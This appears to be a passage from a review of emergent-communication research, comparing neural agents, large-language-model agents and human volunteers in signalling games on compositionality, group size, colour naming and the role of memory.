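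In their game, the speaker sees a picture of simple shapes, alone or in rows and grids. It sends up to eight characters from an alphabet of eight (A, B, C, 0, 1, 2, + and \*), and the listener picks the matching picture from four. The agents first interact freely, with a limited range of shapes and quantities. They then go through 100 practice examples once, with feedback, which include new shapes and larger numbers. The 100 test examples add further new shapes and numbers, and the agents get no feedback. The rules exclude models pretrained on human language or mathematics, because the aim is to see whether agents can develop numbers from scratch.

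Ten pairs of people got 87% of the test questions right, and the best of five neural systems got 72%. Guessing would give 25%. The neural systems' accuracy also fell more than people's did between practice and the test. One system matched the best system's 83% in practice but scored 65% on the test.

Most pairs of people reserved positions in the message for the type of shape and the numbers of rows and columns. These messages were quick to decode, but the method failed when a picture had too many kinds of shape to fit. One pair worked out that the pictures were built on base-three numbers and used base three too. Their only mistake on the test was on a question with nothing new in it.

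The gap between people and machines is less informative than it seems. People already knew how to count, and each pair answered only ten test questions. Each neural system was a network that learned to compress a picture into eight symbols and rebuild it, with a second network to choose the closest match, so it was not really a pair of agents inventing a language. Cooper and Cooper also concede that a system might do well by matching pixels, or by detecting which pictures contain something new, without any concept of number.

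The benchmark also lets researchers design their own training for the first phase, so one system could beat another because it had better training examples. That freedom makes sense while nobody knows how to teach agents to count, but a fair comparison would require each group to publish its examples so that others could train on them.

Math Takes Two scores only whether the listener understood, while XferBench scores only the messages. A researcher could run both on the same agents, but they would favor different kinds of language. An alphabet of eight symbols allows at most 3 bits of entropy per symbol, whereas the languages that did best on XferBench used about 1,000 symbols. A code that works well for counting shapes would probably be of little help in learning a human language such as Danish.

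## Testing claims about human language

A benchmark can show which language is more useful to an engineer, but scientists who simulate emergent communication usually want to learn something about people. Whether they succeed depends on how they use the simulation.

Some researchers study the simulation for its own sake. Kharitonov and colleagues, for example, found that agents send little more information than a task requires, a result about neural networks that would hold however people talk. Other researchers use the simulation as a model of human language, most often of its unrecorded beginnings. The agents must then behave like people in the respects that matter. Evidence that restarting agents makes their codes more compositional supports a claim about generations of children only if children and networks respond similarly to the need to learn a language.

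Researchers can't check claims about how human language began against the first languages, but they can test whether neural agents behave like volunteers who invent a small language in a laboratory. A match is necessary but not enough to support such a claim, because networks may reach the same result as people for a different reason.

### Three findings about people

Galke, Ram and Raviv (2022), in *Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution*, applied this test to three findings about compositionality.

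| Finding | Evidence from people | Neural agents by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional languages are easier to learn | Adults learn artificial languages faster and better if they are more compositional | Reproduced in several experiments |
| Compositional languages help with new meanings | People who learn more compositional languages describe new objects in ways that other learners share | Not reproduced, since agents often generalize well without a compositional code |
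| Larger groups develop more compositional languages | Groups of eight develop more structure than groups of four | Not reproduced with discrete messages, except partly in one study |

Researchers still dispute the finding about new meanings, as the experiments on generalization showed, but some of the mismatch may come from the games. In *Deep Neural Networks and Humans Both Benefit from Compositional Language Structure* (2024), the same three researchers gave networks ready-made languages that varied in structure. Networks that learned the more compositional languages generalized more systematically and agreed more with one another and with human learners. So structure helps networks learn an existing language, though they seem to need it less when two of them invent a language together and can adapt to each other's quirks.

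Galke and colleagues explain the mismatches by two opposing pressures on human languages, to be expressive and to be easy to remember. A language with an unrelated word for every meaning is hard to remember, and a language with one word for everything can't distinguish between meanings. People under both pressures settle on parts that they can reuse. The usual neural experiments reward agents for being understood but put little pressure on them to keep the language simple.

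One missing constraint is limited memory. If everyone in a group of eight had private words for the same 23 scenes, each person would have to remember 161 words used by the other seven, compared with 69 in a group of four. A systematic language would make this unnecessary. Neural networks usually have enough weights to memorize every partner's words, so Galke and colleagues want networks too small to store a separate message for each meaning from each partner. Resnick and colleagues predicted a similar upper limit on network size but did not find it, so the evidence for such a limit in neural agents is still weak.

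The other missing constraint is that people both speak and listen. Of the 15 neural experiments that Galke and colleagues tabulated, only one had agents that switched between speaking and listening. They suggest that each agent use some of the same weights for producing and understanding messages.

### From eight people to a thousand agents

Research on group size is the field's best example of studies building on one another. It started from surveys of thousands of human languages, which had found simpler grammars in larger communities. But larger communities also tend to have more adult learners and looser social ties, either of which could be the cause.

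To isolate the effect of group size, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019), in *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, put 144 Dutch-speaking adults into 12 groups of four and 12 groups of eight. One person typed an invented description of an unfamiliar shape moving across the screen, and a partner used it to pick the scene from eight candidates. Partners alternated roles, and the pairings changed every round. Everyone had the same amount of interaction, but each pair met at least four times in the small groups and twice in the larger ones.

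The groups started with random words, and many ended up with a grammar. One participant in a larger group typed "wowo-ik" for a shape moving up and to the right, where "wowo" named the shape, "i" meant up and "k" meant right. The researchers measured structure with a correlation much like topographic similarity. By the end, it was 0.11 higher in the larger groups, with a standard error of 0.04. Some small groups never developed a systematic grammar. The researchers had also predicted that larger groups would take longer to agree on words, but found no difference.

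A further analysis tested why group size mattered. Linguistic structure increased more after rounds in which a group had used many competing descriptions for the same scene. Once the analysis accounted for this variety, the number of times partners had met no longer had a significant effect. People apparently generalize when there are too many variants to memorize.

Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, looked for benefits of larger populations of neural agents. They trained 1, 10 or 50 senders with as many receivers, pairing them at random. The sender described a photograph in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the receiver had to find it among 1,024 candidates. The table gives accuracy on new photographs, averaged over ten runs except where noted.

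| Population | Photographs of faces | Photographs from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| Best of the ten single pairs | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs, with senders imitating the most successful one | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Larger populations had no consistent advantage. The researchers compared them mainly with the best single pair, because training ten pairs together takes about as much compute as training ten separately and keeping the best. That comparison suits engineering, but the average pair is a better baseline for a claim about communities. Compared with the average pair, ten pairs trained together did slightly better on faces and slightly worse on ImageNet.

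The experiment also used different measures from the human one. Topographic similarity did not predict generalization on photographs, so Chaabouni and colleagues compared populations by accuracy, resistance to noise and how easily new receivers learned the language. Increasing population size did not reliably improve these qualities, but the results do not show whether larger populations developed more structure.

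Rita, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication*, measured the structure of messages in a reconstruction game with 256 objects. With 2 to 20 senders and as many receivers, all trained alike, population size correlated negatively (−0.14 to −0.52) with topographic similarity, generalization, agreement between senders and the consistency of each sender's messages. Receivers could easily memorize messages in this game. If each sender has one message per object, 20 senders use at most about 4,100 different messages for the 205 training objects, and each receiver's recurrent layer has about 130,000 weights.

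Rita and colleagues then varied how often each agent's weights were updated. In these mixed populations, topographic similarity was on average 22% higher with 20 senders than with 2, and the senders' messages became almost identical. The researchers attribute this to slow receivers, which force senders to use codes that are easy to learn. A larger population is more likely to include a very slow receiver. If one receiver in ten is that slow, a group of two receivers has a 19% chance of including one, and a group of 20 has an 88% chance.

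This matches the human result, but probably for a different reason. The effect of group size in the human experiment seemed to come from the variety of descriptions people saw, and Rita and colleagues say it is unclear how their training speeds relate to human behavior. The larger mixed populations also scored below the best population of two senders and two receivers, whose senders learned much faster than its receivers.

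The most informative explanation came a year later. Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, calculated what a perfect receiver would learn if it trained with every sender:

$$\rho^*(x \mid m) = \frac{\bar{\pi}(m \mid x)\, p(x)}{\sum_y \bar{\pi}(m \mid y)\, p(y)}$$

Here $\rho^*(x \mid m)$ is the probability the receiver gives to object $x$ after message $m$, $p(x)$ is how often $x$ occurs, and $\bar{\pi}(m \mid x)$ is the average probability with which the senders use $m$ for $x$. The receiver treats all the senders as one sender with many synonyms. If one sender calls a red square "ba" and another calls it "cd", the receiver learns both words. The receiver can confuse objects only when two senders use the same message for different ones, and the senders can avoid this because messages are plentiful. There are about 10 trillion possible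 messages of ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and 20 senders with private words for 10,000 objects would use 200,000 of them. The senders therefore have no reason to agree, however many there are.

Michel and colleagues changed one part of the training so that each receiver learned only from the messages of one assigned sender, while senders still earned rewards from all the receivers they played with. To earn rewards from the other receivers, a sender had to use words they had learned from their own senders. With the usual training, topographic similarity was about 0.30 in populations of 3 pairs and populations of 20. With the new training, populations of 20 pairs scored about 0.10 higher than populations of 5. Letting receivers learn from other senders just one time in ten lowered the score again.

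They also arranged 20 sender-receiver pairs in a ring and trained each sender only with the receivers in its own pair and the neighboring pairs. On photographs, agents that had never played together succeeded 5% of the time after the usual training and 96% after the new training. In a game with attribute lists, the improvement was smaller and varied widely, from 8% to 40%.

The change therefore explains much of the missing size effect. It resembles limited memory, since a receiver can't learn everyone's private words, but the researchers impose this limit by rule. If memory is the real cause, training smaller receivers in the usual way should also restore the size effect.

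In 2026, Toquebiau and colleagues used a setup closer to human conversation. Their agents use the same weights to speak and to listen, and they learn only from the symbols they exchange and the outcome of each round. Listeners also learn to imitate the speaker's choice of symbol. The table shows how often two agents in a population of ten used the same symbol for the same scene.

| Type of scene | Fixed roles | Both roles | Both roles and imitation |
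|---|---|---|---|
| Three colors | 6% | 76% | 93% |
| Everyday objects | 2% | 54% | 94% |
| Faces | 14% | 68% | 83% |
| Everyday scenes | 10% | 67% | 82% |

Having agents both speak and listen accounted for most of the improvement, as Galke and colleagues would expect. Imitation helped less when roles were fixed. Adding it to fixed-role agents that described faces raised agreement only from 14% to 19%. These listeners had fairly small networks but could still learn every speaker's private code, which is some evidence against the idea that smaller networks alone would solve the problem.

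Agreement hardly depended on population size. It was 91.2% with 10 agents, 91.6% with 100 and 92.0% with 1,000, after the same number of rounds per agent. This matches the human experiment, where larger groups agreed on words about as well as small ones. Testing whether population size also produces structure would require a version of the experiment with longer messages.

### Color words

In one case, researchers used human languages to make a correct prediction about neural agents. Languages divide up the range of colors in very different ways, but earlier research had found that their color-naming systems balance complexity and accuracy efficiently. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that a word carries about the color the speaker means. Accuracy is how well a listener can recover that color. With eight equally common colors, a system of two words that cover four colors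 each has a complexity of 1 bit, and a system with a separate word for each color has a complexity of 3 bits. At any given level of complexity, words that group similar colors are more accurate than words that group blue with yellow.

In *Communicating Artificial Neural Networks Develop Efficient Color-Naming Systems* (2021), Rahma Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether neural agents balance complexity and accuracy as human languages do. A sender named a color with one symbol, and a receiver used the symbol to pick that color out of a pair. The agents' systems had combinations of complexity and accuracy close to those of human languages. Agents that had to distinguish more similar colors developed more complex systems, which might also explain some of the variation between human communities. When the researchers allowed continuous messages, the systems became more complex and less efficient.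 This suggests that using discrete words pushes both people and networks toward simple systems.

*Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) shows that many highly efficient systems look little like human ones, including some that the 2021 agents developed. This can happen because different systems can be equally efficient. If eight evenly spaced hues form a circle and four words each cover two neighbors, there are two equally efficient ways to place the boundaries, and a language community might use only one of them.

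The 2023 study then combined communication with iterated learning, in which new networks learn from the output of earlier ones. The resulting systems were efficient and closer to human systems than to other efficient ones. Neither communication nor iterated learning produced this result as clearly on its own. The analogy succeeded on efficiency, but the boundaries between colors were a harder test, which agents passed only with a further assumption about how languages are handed down.

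### Whether compositionality is the right target

The color experiments succeeded with single symbols, so compositionality played no part. In *Biology and Compositionality* (2019), the philosopher Travis LaCroix argued that compositionality is the wrong target for research on the origins of language. Compositional signals seem to be rare or absent among other animals. If so, an explanation that moves directly from simple signals to compositional ones skips stages that evolution would have had to pass through. LaCroix recommends studying reflexivity instead, the ability of communication to act on itself, so that signals agents already share can shape later ones.

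The objection bears on a long-running dispute between linguists who think animal-like communication turned into language gradually (gradualists) and those who think the transition was sudden (saltationists). In their 2024 review, Boldt and Mortensen point out that researchers can observe only the two ends of this history, animal communication and modern languages, and that realistic simulations should try to connect them. The usual signaling game starts partway between the two. The researcher supplies objects with neatly separated attributes, messages long enough to have parts, and a reward for naming things, which makes it easy for a compositional code to develop.

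A reasonable reply is that compositionality may be rare in animals because it is what makes human language unusual, in which case it is what needs explaining. The biological evidence has also changed since 2019. In 2025 Mélissa Berthet and colleagues reported that wild bonobos combine calls compositionally. LaCroix's argument is weaker against claims about existing languages, such as the effect of group size, because volunteers develop compositional languages under conditions that researchers can vary.

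### Agents that already know a language

Agents built on large language models are poor stand-ins for the first human speakers, because any structure in their codes may come from the human text they were trained on, which probably includes papers about signaling games.

*Collaborative Meaning-Making* (Kouwenhoven, 2025) acknowledges that experiments with volunteers have a similar weakness, because adults already speak a language. The Dutch speakers who invented "wowo-ik", for example, already knew what a compositional language was. But volunteers' existing habits are at least human, whereas a language model's habits depend on its design as well as on human text.

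The instructions can add to the problem by telling agents to do things that an account of how language began would have to explain. In *From Signals to Structure*, two copies of gpt-5.4-mini played 200 rounds with eight objects that differed in color, shape and size. The prompt told them to develop consistent conventions and to use different codes for different objects.

The experiment is more useful as a test of memory. All the agents could see the last 20 rounds, and some could also keep a private notebook of up to 150 words. The table gives results for the last 50 rounds. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

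| Possible messages | Accuracy with notebook | Accuracy without | Topographic similarity with notebook | Topographic similarity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 54% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 87% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 64 | 76% | 58% | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Agents did worst with exactly as many messages as objects, contradicting the hypothesis that this number would work best. With eight messages, agents that accidentally used one message for two objects had no spare message to fix the mistake, and about half the runs never recovered. Extra messages helped most when agents had a notebook to record what they had agreed on. The notebook was also more useful than a longer history. With 64 messages, agents without a notebook did no better when they could see 40 past rounds.

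Most of the codes were closer to lists of names than to compositional languages, even though the model had learned from human text. With 25 messages, agents without a notebook were less accurate but had more structured codes, as one might expect if limited memory favors structure. With 64 messages there was no such difference. Each of these conditions had only three runs, and the scores varied widely, so the results at most justify a larger experiment.

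Comparisons like these can be valid even though the model has been pretrained, because both groups use the same model and differ only in memory. The conclusion applies to agents that already know a language and might not hold for agents that start without one.

Kouwenhoven used language models to study how a language changes to suit its users. Fifteen pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs learned an artificial language with unstructured labels for pictures that varied in shape, color and number. They then used it to communicate. After the learning phase, people matched labels and pictures correctly 47% of the time and reproduced 10% of the labels. The models scored 97% and 45%, partly because their prompts contained the information they needed, so they had almost no memory limit.

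The languages of people and models then changed in different ways. Pairs of people improved from 52% to 80% over four rounds of communication, while pairs of models did not improve after the first round. The models also made their labels longer and reused them more, so only 62% of their labels were unique, compared with 84% for people. Mixed pairs reached 66%, and their languages were more like those of people than those of models. Nine of the 15 people in mixed pairs thought their partner was human.

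In all three groups, more structured languages led to better communication. Since every pair played the same game, the differences between the languages probably come from the users. Kouwenhoven attributes the shorter and more varied labels in mixed pairs to a human preference for simplicity and efficiency. A further experiment could remove the vocabulary from the prompt and limit the model's memory. If memory explains the difference, the model's labels should become more like people's.
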